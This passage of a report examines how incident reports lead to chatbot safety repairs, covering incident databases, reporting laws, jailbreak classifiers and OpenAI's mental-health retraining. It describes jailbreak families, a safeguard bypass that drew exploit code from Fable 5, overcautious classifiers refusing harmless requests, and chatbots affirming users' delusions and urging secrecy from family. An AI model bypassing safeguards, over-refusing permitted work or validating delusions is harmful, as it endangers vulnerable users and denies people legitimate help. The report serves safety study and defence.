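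The databases can also mislead readers about trends, because reports can increase with use even if chatbots become safer. Matching AIID entries rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers estimate that conversations about suicide and self-harm tripled while the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. They are not very sure of this, as their model gives a 59% probability that use grew while the average conversation became safer. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports that incidents in the AIID as a whole rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but far more people were using AI by then.

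*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents in the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC databases that involved children. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, and none from a child. The databases probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion, because these rarely produce a single event that someone can report.

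Some patterns in the AI Incident Database (AIID) reflect its contributors' interests. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 of its incidents and found that almost all the sources were in English and that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes 148 entries added between May and July 2026, of which 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers. The entries also included a cluster from Kosovo, because Atherton had chosen to search the local press there.

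For these reasons, the number of entries about a company is a poor measure of how safe its products are. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. That could be because ChatGPT is less safe than its rivals, or because more people use it and more reporters write about it.

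### Do companies use the databases?

There is no public evidence that a company has repaired a chatbot because of an entry in any of these databases. Companies may read the databases privately, but they have contributed very little to them. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports that AIID editors had labelled as responses to incidents. Only five were official statements from the company responsible, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The five statements lacked the technical detail that another developer would need, and no company appeared to have submitted any of the 163 reports itself.

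A company is unlikely to learn about its own failures from public incident records. The AI Incident Database added Raine's entry on 26 August 2025, the day his parents sued OpenAI, which by then had other ways of hearing about the case. The database is more useful to OpenAI's competitors, who could check their own chatbots for the same faults. It also helps outsiders see whether a problem keeps coming back.

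### How aviation and software handle reports

Aviation has much better incident information to work with. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents in the United States and publishes its findings. For less serious events, pilots and air traffic controllers can write confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. These reports go to NASA, not straight to the regulator, and NASA removes names before sharing them. Pilots have a good reason to admit mistakes because the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days.

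AI companies have a good reason not to make their incident records public. McGregor points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain a company's detailed internal account of how its product hurt someone. The risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He advises companies to collect incident reports internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

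This might speed up repairs, but other companies and the public would learn nothing new. Court cases have also produced some of the most detailed evidence about harmful conversations, and protecting companies from lawsuits could mean less of it. And confidential reporting works in aviation partly because pilots usually know when something has gone wrong. Chatbot users may not realise it for some time. Allan Brooks took about three weeks, and Jim, the sign-maker, took months.

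In software security, a researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes the details. The CVE system gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw and check whether their version is affected. An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) also has a number, but no list of affected versions or link to a fix.

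*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI. Outside researchers would file standard reports that identify the system and version and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of problems, not just security, and promise not to punish or sue people who test their systems in good faith. A central body would send each report to every developer that might be affected, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

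Such reports would contain much of what Raine's entry lacks, but a company might struggle to tell good-faith testing from misuse, and sharing an unrepaired flaw widely makes a leak more likely. Reviewers could also receive more weak reports than they can read. McGregor, who supports sharing incidents, warns that security methods don't neatly fit other kinds of AI harm. A security researcher can often demonstrate a software bug on demand, but a chatbot's flaws are harder to demonstrate because its replies vary.

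The proposal would work best for researchers such as Luke Nicholls, who ran the same delusional conversation on five models and could supply the steps he followed. It would help the sister in the radio example less, because she has only a few photographs.

### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, but most set the reporting threshold far above a harmful conversation with one person. The table lists the main duties under the EU AI Act, two California laws (SB 53 and SB 243) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

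| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Recipient and deadline | Would it cover one user's conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health | National authority, within 15 days, or 10 for a death | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, as above | EU AI Office, "without undue delay" | Yes, if it led to death or serious harm |
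| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches or losses of control | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost never |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | The yearly number of referrals to crisis services, and the company's suicide protocols | California's Office of Suicide Prevention, every year from July 2027 | Only as part of a total |
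| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar incidents to SB 53 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Almost never |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One suicide encouraged by a chatbot would fall far below that threshold. The EU's definition has no minimum number of victims, so a single death could count if the AI system led to it directly or indirectly.

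A provider covered by Article 73 must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. Companies may hesitate to report because of the legal risk. To make reporting easier, the *Reporting Template* (2025), a form for notifying market surveillance authorities, states that a submission is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or contributed to the incident. This may reassure a company's lawyers somewhat, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a plaintiff from asking for the report.

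Engineers at other companies might never see these reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. They also say that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require public disclosure. A US bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main types of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures.

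If the man in the radio example hid his delusion from his family but came to no serious harm, none of these laws would require the company to report his conversation. If he were hospitalized with psychosis, the EU duty might apply. SB 243 requires a count of referrals to crisis services, which would probably omit him in either case because a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is unlikely to refer the user for help. Because the count depends on whether the chatbot recognizes danger, a rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger or that the chatbot had become better at recognizing them.

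## How does a report become a classifier?

When someone reports a dangerous reply, the company can train a classifier to block similar messages without changing the chatbot's model. Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so a company can retrain them far more often. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest attacks, because retraining a leading model is slow and expensive.

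Companies were using classifiers to moderate text before ChatGPT came out. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2022) describes one such system at OpenAI, and researchers still use OpenAI's moderation tool to label harmful text. A classifier usually needs thousands of examples, but a company facing a new problem may have only one or two reports. Most published research on this difficulty concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

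### From three reports to a working filter

Suppose a company receives three reports that its chatbot explained how to make a poisonous gas at home. It could build a classifier in seven steps:

1. Collect the full conversations and mark the messages that the classifier should have blocked.
2. Have a language model write hundreds of variants, such as the same request about other poisons or in other words.
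3. Add harmless examples. These include ordinary chats and near misses, such as a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Without the near misses, the classifier might learn to block any mention of chemicals.
4. Train the classifier, often a small language model, to give harmful messages high scores and harmless ones low scores.
5. Set a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a message.
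6. Test the classifier on harmful and harmless messages that it did not see in training.
7. Deploy it, perhaps starting with a shadow run, in which it scores real conversations without blocking anything.

The company also has to decide what the classifier will read. An input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers. It causes little delay, and users can still watch the reply appear word by word. An output classifier reads the reply, so it can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. But if it checks only the complete reply, every user has to wait for that check. If it checks the reply as it appears, the user may see part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it.

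Some replies are harmful only in context. If the man in the radio example asks whether the songs are meant for him, "Yes, I think you're right" is a harmful reply, but the same words would be fine in most other chats. An exchange classifier can distinguish these cases because its input includes both the reply and the message that prompted it.

### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a new kind of attack a company could block after seeing just one example of it. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to build defences that would stop every jailbreak, and people had publicly broken some of the best within hours of release.

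The team used six published families of jailbreak. Some disguise a harmful request, some surround it with misleading context, and one builds up to it over several messages. For each family, the team prepared one set of attacks to train the defences, a second set of the same kind to test them, and a third set of modified attacks that were not used in training. Each set used a different 100 harmful requests, so a defence could not succeed by memorising the topics.

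They then generated variants, a step they call proliferation. A language model received an example attack, summarised its strategy and imitated it with a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per family. Five defences learned from the results:

| Defence | How it uses the examples | How it did on modified attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains a small language model that screens incoming messages | Best of the five |
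| Regex | Writes text patterns and blocks messages that match them | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Embedding | Turns each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then trains a simple classifier on those numbers | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the screening model the five most similar examples before it judges a message | Held up better than regex and embedding |
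| Defence prompt | Adds text to the user's message to neutralise an attack | Sometimes better than on the original attacks |

The researchers tried each defence on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. After one example from each family of attacks, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of attacks from the same families by an average of 99.6%, and that of the modified attacks by 93.6%.

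Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When guard fine-tuning used only the reported examples, 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full set of variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped guard fine-tuning, though less consistently, and made little difference to the other defences.

A defence that blocked every message would stop every attack, so the team also measured refusals on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations that its creators had filtered for inappropriate content. All five methods increased refusals of these harmless messages, but guard fine-tuning added very few. The harmless training examples also included WildChat messages, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the screening model may partly have learned what those messages look like. A company whose users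 write differently could therefore get more false alarms.

The paper doesn't explain why the text patterns did so much worse on modified attacks. A likely reason is that a pattern matches particular strings of characters. If the reported attacks share an unusual phrase, a pattern can reliably block messages containing it but will miss the same request worded without it. A language model has already learned from its general training that different sentences can mean the same thing, so it can apply one example more widely. This explanation fits the embedding method less well, because that method also compares meanings.

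The experiment also assumes that the company can detect a successful attack after the user has received the harmful reply. In the study, another language model did this automatically. A real company must first find the conversation, and must still have a copy of it. Anthropic, for example, requires people who use Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to let it keep their prompts and the replies for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

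Rapid response can't undo the harm from the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore think it works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker would need to use the jailbreak for a long time. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, a company needs a strong defence before the first report arrives.

### When attacks change

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a classifier's training data goes out of date. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained only on data from the first month missed 0.2% of attacks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

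They then retrained the detector every week, using its own judgments about the previous week's messages as training labels. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, it caught 99.7% of attacks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector trained only once. Retraining with human labels did no better. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's detector still recognised most of the next week's attacks, which limited the risk that training on its own judgments would reinforce its mistakes.

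Self-training worked less well when the detector started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The detector also failed badly on new types of attack, catching only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks in two families it had never seen. A slower method, which tests what a suspicious prompt does to a model instead of relying on its wording, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate on familiar attacks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. A company that relied only on self-training could detect known attacks very well but miss almost all attacks of a new type, so it still needs reports from users and researchers.

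Detecting jailbreaks may also be harder in the real world than on this dataset. The researchers simulated much of the attack traffic from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, and they assumed that attackers would not adapt their prompts to the detector.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a classifier that detects new attacks by itself. They had worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. Their classifier measures how far each message is from its training data and updates itself on the unfamiliar ones. It found 95.5% of the unfamiliar attacks, with 96.8% precision. It reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, compared with four for Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta.

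An update can also make a classifier forget what it learned earlier. When Yang and colleagues changed all of their classifier's weights, it scored 80% on ordinary prompts, using a measure that combines precision and recall. Training only a small set of added weights gave 85%, and the classifier still blocked nearly all of the new attacks. But every unfamiliar prompt in these tests was an attack. Real users also send harmless messages that differ from a classifier's training data, such as messages in a language that rarely appears there, and a system that treats unfamiliarity as a warning sign could learn to block them.

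### What a threshold costs

The results from *JailbreaksOverTime* can illustrate what happens when a company adjusts a threshold. In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 1,000 are jailbreaks and 999,000 are harmless. A low threshold blocks 1% of the harmless messages, and a high one blocks 0.1%.

| Detector | Threshold | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
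| Trained once | Low | 980 | 20 | 9,990 |
| Trained once | High | 958 | 42 | 999 |
| Retrained weekly | Low | 998 | 2 | 9,990 |
| Retrained weekly | High | 997 | 3 | 999 |

For the detector trained once, lowering the threshold catches 22 more jailbreaks but blocks 8,991 more harmless messages, or about 409 for each extra jailbreak. The exact ratio is uncertain because both of this detector's catch rates have a margin of error of two percentage points. The ratio would be higher if jailbreaks were rarer than one message in a thousand.

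With weekly retraining, the detector catches more jailbreaks at the high threshold than the older detector does at the low one, and it blocks a tenth as many harmless messages. Lowering the retrained detector's threshold would catch only one more jailbreak and would again block 8,991 more harmless messages. A company that can retrain its detector weekly should therefore do that before it lowers the threshold.

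Whether 409 harmless messages are too many to block depends on how much harm the missed jailbreak could do. Blocking them would be unreasonable if it only stopped one person from getting a chatbot to swear, but it might be justified if it stopped someone from getting serious help with a biological weapon.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers from written rules, so it doesn't have to wait for reports. These rules, called a "constitution", list what the classifier should allow and block, and a language model generates training examples from them. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making a chemical weapon.

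According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different requests, but it refused too many harmless questions. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by an estimated 23.7%, based on the amount of text the classifiers would process and Anthropic's prices.

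*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less computation because it checks messages in two stages. The first check, called a probe, uses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe can be oversensitive without annoying users because it never blocks anything by itself.

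The researchers compared four designs. Testers tried to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted a bypass as serious if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
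| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large Claude model. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because the last figure for bypasses is based on only one found in about 198,000 attempts, and a second would have doubled it.

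The refusal figures are harder to interpret. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long shadow run that began in December 2025. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries and reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the share of all queries flagged, so some of those flags may have been correct. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop only about a third. False alarms were rare by either comparison, at least for a classifier that covers only these weapons.

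### A reported jailbreak in practice

Fable 5 needed much broader classifiers because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and at complex biology. When the classifiers flag a request, an older and less capable model usually answers it. Anthropic chose a threshold that would also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. SC Media reported a complaint from Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, that the model refused even to read a blog post.

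Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that by 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique, so it's unclear how widely the repair applies. The reported behaviour may not have been very dangerous, since the company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

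Anthropic drafted a severity scale with other companies to help decide which reported jailbreaks need an urgent repair. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools don't, works for many kinds of attack, is easy to use and is easy to find. If it adds nothing to what attackers can already do, it gets the lowest rating, however impressive it is. Under the draft, a reviewer can raise the calculated severity but not lower it.

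Anthropic also had to decide whether to tell users when a classifier had acted. It initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company wanted to make visible ones more robust, which takes time. Hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. After users objected, Anthropic apologized, called this "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to show users every time one of these safeguards acted (quoted in Willison, 2026).

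A company can also retrain a classifier to block less. Fable 5's biology classifier initially blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now get help with lab results and symptoms, although the classifier still blocked professional work in fields such as virology. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests but doesn't say how many more it misses than the old one.

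### Why slow emotional harm is harder

A request for dangerous information often fits in a single message, and a company can write a fairly clear rule about it, but a delusion may grow over weeks of messages that each look harmless. The jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* were all single messages, and AdaptiveGuard's main training data contained only prompts of fewer than 100 characters. Cunningham and colleagues used longer exchanges, but cut them off at 20,000 tokens for one analysis. That is about 15,000 English words, less than 2% of the length of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT.

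Generating variants is also harder. If a model rewrites a request for a poison recipe, the result is usually still a request for one. But a small change to the radio conversation can turn a man who hears secret messages into a listener who is joking or writing a short story, which changes the right reply. Someone has to label each variant, and because even clinicians often disagree about such replies, the classifier will learn their disagreements.

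Classifiers can still detect some of the signs, as OpenAI's tools did when Adler ran them on Brooks's conversation. A company could add up these signs over a long chat and act when the total gets high enough, if it has first tested the method on many harmless chats.

Rapid response should suit slow harm if someone recognises the harm early enough, for example in the first week. Each reply does little damage by itself, so the company would then have time to step in.

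Even when a classifier flags a message correctly, the company still has to decide what to do next. A refusal solves most of the problem when a user wants a recipe for poison. But if a frightened man asks whether the radio is talking to him, blocking his message could leave him more isolated. He needs a better answer, and a classifier can't write one.

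## How does a report become training data?

To give that man a better answer, a company usually has to retrain the model. OpenAI has described this work in some detail for an update it released on 3 October 2025, after months of reports about users in crisis. The update changed GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, and covered conversations in which users showed signs of psychosis, mania or other severe symptoms, talked about suicide or self-harm, or seemed to rely too heavily on the chatbot for emotional support.

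### The five steps

OpenAI first wrote a taxonomy for each area, defining which conversations count as sensitive and how to answer them. The mental health taxonomy includes isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

Second, OpenAI measured how often the model fell short, using tests, data from real conversations and user research. Third, outside clinicians checked the definitions and policies. Fourth, OpenAI retrained the model and changed the product, for example by adding reminders to take a break. Fifth, it measured again. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for later models.

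OpenAI drew more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, and others analysed replies, rated their safety or gave general advice. OpenAI calls the clinicians who graded the new model independent, but it doesn't say whether any of them had also written ideal replies. Any who had might have favoured a model that wrote the way they did.

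### One conversation, three uses

OpenAI hasn't published a real chat alongside the training material made from it, but the radio example shows how the process might work. Suppose the company has permission to use the man's chat. Staff would remove identifying details and cut the transcript just before the chatbot tells him he is right to keep the pattern secret from his family.

A clinician then writes the reply the chatbot should have given. It might say that noticing the pattern sounds exciting and frightening, that the order of the songs is not a message to him, and that his sister would probably want to know how little he has been sleeping. The transcript and this reply form one example for supervised fine-tuning.

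One example teaches the model very little, and many examples about radios might teach it only about radios. The company therefore needs conversations about other delusions, at other stages and in other languages. The total may still be fairly small. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few examples, each clinician's judgment has a large effect.

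The same failure can also become a grading rule for reinforcement learning. A separate grading model could score replies against a list such as this invented one:

| What the reply does | Points |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges how the man feels | +2 |
| Says plainly that the songs carry no message for him | +4 |
| Suggests that he talk to someone he trusts | +2 |
| Supports hiding the matter from his family | −6 |

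A kind reply that suggests calling the user's sister but doesn't answer his question about the songs would score 4, and one that also answers the question would score 8. A grading rule like this can cover thousands of conversations that no clinician has read. But the model may learn to satisfy the rule mechanically and start telling every listener who asks about a playlist to confide in a relative, so the company has to penalise that too. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to count both harm and over-refusal as failures.

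The third use is as an item in a challenge set, where each new model has to continue the transcript. The conversations in OpenAI's tests are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). (A system card is a report on a model's safety tests.)

A company shouldn't test a model on a conversation it was trained on, because the model could pass by repeating the answer it learned. If that conversation involved a user's delusion about a radio station, changing the station's name for the test wouldn't help much. The test should use a different delusion, such as one about number plates, to check whether the fix works beyond the original case.

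### What the update achieved

OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Area | Estimated fall in substandard replies in production traffic | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Automated score on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% |
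| *Compared with* | *GPT-5, August version* | *GPT-4o* | *GPT-5, August version* |

Counting failures instead of successes makes the last column easier to compare with the others. On the mental health set, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. The share fell by 61% for suicide and self-harm and by 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians therefore found the smallest improvement in each of the three areas.

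Part of the reason may be that the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish the clinicians' ratings of the August version of GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of the improvement they saw came from the October update.

The automated scores may also be higher than the clinicians' ratings because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. A high automated score is therefore mainly evidence that the model learned the company's rules, and a clinician can still dislike a reply that follows all of them.

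The way OpenAI chose the test conversations probably also exaggerates the gain. According to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the company built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail 100 of 1,000 difficult prompts, and 40 of those failures are the same. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 60%, although neither is better. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 27% to 92%, but it could explain some of it.

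The production estimates are closer to what users experienced, but they don't isolate the effect of retraining. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% drop to both the improved model and additional safeguards. It also gives no starting rate for the production or clinician results, so a 65% drop could mean that substandard replies fell from 20% of relevant conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

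Together, the three measures are good evidence that the model improved. The clinicians' figures are probably the safest guide to how much its replies improved in difficult conversations, because they depend least on the company's own grading model.

Retraining could also have changed the model's behavior in other areas. Of the 13 safety categories in the addendum, 12 improved and one, extremism, fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and OpenAI gives no margins of error for them, so they may be due to chance.

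### What it means when clinicians disagree

Some of the 71–77% agreement among the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI would have happened by chance. A common way to correct for this is to subtract chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divide by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

(observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If clinicians called half the replies desirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the score corrected for chance would be between 0.42 and 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. If they called 80% of the replies desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and the corrected score would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but doesn't publish the share of desirable replies, so outsiders can't calculate the actual score.

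Random mistakes by clinicians would make an improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of replies. Two of them would then agree about 75% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a drop of 49%. Such mistakes could therefore be another reason why the clinicians found less improvement than the automated tests.

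But clinicians may disagree for reasons that more careful rating can't remove. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models on eight qualities, after agreeing on how to use the scale. Their reliability statistic is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when ratings of the same reply are barely more alike than ratings of different replies. The statistic ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on replies about suicide and self-harm and highest on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

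In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One approach put immediate safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and a third paid more attention to culture. These differences produced consistent gaps between their ratings, as large as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The study had only three raters, who used finer scales than OpenAI's two verdicts, so its figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 71–77% agreement. Still, the findings make it harder to treat the disagreement as random error.

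This matters for training because companies often average experts' ratings. Suppose a psychiatrist who puts safety first gives 5 points to a reply that immediately offers a crisis line and 2 to one that gently asks what happened. A colleague who puts engagement first gives the opposite scores. Both replies average 3.5, so training favours neither. If both psychiatrists give 4 to a reply that does a bit of each, training will favour it even though neither psychiatrist thinks it is best.

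Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement instead of averaging it away. A company could, for example, train the model to recognise when each approach is appropriate. OpenAI's taxonomies use the simpler method of choosing one policy and applying it to everyone, which makes the chatbot more predictable. But a grading model that enforces the policy can rate 92% of responses as compliant even when many competent clinicians would have preferred a different answer.

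### Why rare failures are hard to count

Suppose that reviewers read 300,000 messages chosen at random and find no failures. It would be wrong to conclude that there are none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

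If reviewers find no failures in 300,000 messages, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000, provided the reviewers would have recognised every failure. If users sent 10 billion messages a week, that rate would still mean 100,000 failures a week.

Measuring an improvement takes even more data. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 300,000 messages would contain about 30. If the chatbot answered one in ten of these badly, the sample would include about three bad replies. After a repair that prevented 65% of failures, a sample of the same size would include about one. But even without a repair, there would be a 20% chance of finding one or none. To compare about 100 failures before the repair with 35 after it, the company would need a random sample of ten million messages from each version.

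A classifier can pick out the relevant messages so that reviewers have far fewer to read. But the resulting estimate covers only conversations the classifier can recognise, so a repair that works mainly on obvious cases could look better than it is. OpenAI supplements its production estimates with challenge sets, which contain a higher proportion of failures, because failures are scarce in production conversations.

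The two methods gave different results on mental health for GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The model scored 88.3% on the mental health challenge set, down from 94.4% for the October model. In an early trial with real users, it appeared slightly better than the October model, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that result because failures were so rare and the trial was small. For emotional reliance, the challenge set score fell from 98.6% to 94.5%, and the trial also suggested a decline.

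*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of a smaller chatbot, had a similar problem with rare events. It examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors. The study found three cases in which Ash missed a mention of self-harm and none in which a user at risk of suicide failed to receive crisis resources.

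By the same formula, no missed suicide cases in 20,000 conversations means a rate below about 1 in 6,700, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with suicide. The researchers give the three missed mentions as 0.38% of the conversations that a language model had flagged for suicide or self-harm, so it must have flagged about 790. No missed suicide cases among those 790 would rule out only a rate above roughly 0.4%, and the limit would be higher still for the conversations about suicide alone.

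Psychologists read only conversations that the language model had flagged and Ash's own classifier had missed, so they didn't see cases that both had overlooked. The study also measured whether users received crisis resources, which doesn't show whether the rest of the reply was good.

Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash failed far more often on published tests than in real conversations, and they argue that companies should monitor real use continuously instead of relying on a fixed test. The argument is sensible, but the comparison overstates the gap because the tests examined Ash's model alone, while its classifier and crisis banner also protected real users.

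### How scores changed in later models

Scores from different system cards are also hard to compare. The October addendum gave the August version of GPT-5 50.7% for emotional reliance, but the GPT-5.1 card, published 16 days later, gave the same version 68.8%. Nobody had retrained it in between, so the test or the grading must have changed, or the score varied by chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the company keeps changing its policies, graders and test conversations.

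Comparisons within one card are safer. In the GPT-5.1 card, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 46.6% on mental health, about half what the October version of GPT-5 Instant scored. This may help explain OpenAI's plan to route many sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model.

Later results were mixed. OpenAI reported higher scores for GPT-5.2 in all three areas, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* found no improvement on these tests for that model. In OpenAI's tests, its new voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored higher than the previous voice system on self-harm (0.96, up from 0.89), the same on mental health (0.90) and lower on emotional reliance (0.82, down from 0.88). GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, matched or beat its predecessor in every category of the challenge set. OpenAI ran that test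 without the product's other safeguards to see how the model itself behaved.

In the same month, OpenAI released a public test that covers more ordinary situations, such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop it and that most earlier tests had focused on emergencies.

### How Anthropic, Google and Meta compare

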